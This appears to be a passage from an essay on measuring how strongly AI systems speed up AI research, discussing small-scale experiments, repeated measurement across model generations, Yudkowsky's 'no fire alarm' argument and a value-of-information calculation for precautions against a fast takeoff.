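Ho and Whitfill raise a serious problem with their own proposal. Testing whether an idea works in the largest models requires training one, which very few organizations can afford. So they doubt that experiments will fully settle the dispute.

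A series of smaller tests could still help. Testing ten ideas at a thousandth of full size costs about 1 percent as much as one full run, and repeating the tests at several sizes would show whether the best ideas stay the best. AI companies could also publish how often their own small tests correctly predicted the results of large runs. Those records would include few large-run results for ideas that failed in small tests, since companies rarely scale those ideas up. To learn how many good ideas they miss, companies would have to pick a few of the failures at random and try them in larger models.

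The quantities might also change before anyone can use the measurements. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. A measurement from 2024 could therefore be badly out of date by 2027.

The best approach is to repeat the measurements with each new generation of models. Suppose Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 percent more research per point of ability had been 8.5 percent a year earlier. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach their threshold of 15 percent in about nine years. If it had been 5 percent a year earlier, it would reach the threshold in about ten months. We would need two good estimates to tell these cases apart. A series of estimates could still mislead if the growth came in spurts, but it would go out of date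 more slowly than a forecast that assumes nothing changes.

The hardest objection is about timing. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those in a room with two other people who deliberately ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people hesitate in such cases because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave. He expected no equivalent signal for advanced AI. The *October 2017 Newsletter* of MIRI, the institute where he works, quotes his conclusion that people who don't act without such a signal will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

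This is a good argument against waiting for a dramatic change in the trend. It is weaker against measuring the research process, which could give a warning, as Fermi's measurements did. Companies and governments could also create an alarm by agreeing beforehand on what they would do if the feedback passed a certain strength, so that nobody would have to risk looking foolish by acting first. But such an agreement would depend on companies releasing the figures promptly, and Anthropic has already withheld some of the evidence that METR found most useful.

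People also don't need to settle the dispute before they act. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that information is valuable only if it might change what someone does. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the takeoff is fast. It is worth taking if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10 percent. Someone who starts at 50 percent would still take it after two smooth years, which lower the chance to 44 percent, and after the stronger experiment, which lowers it to 20 percent. Only evidence at least nine times as likely on the gradual view as on the fast view would change the decision. If the precaution cost $4.5 billion, the chance would have to be above 45 percent, and two smooth years would be enough to decide against it.
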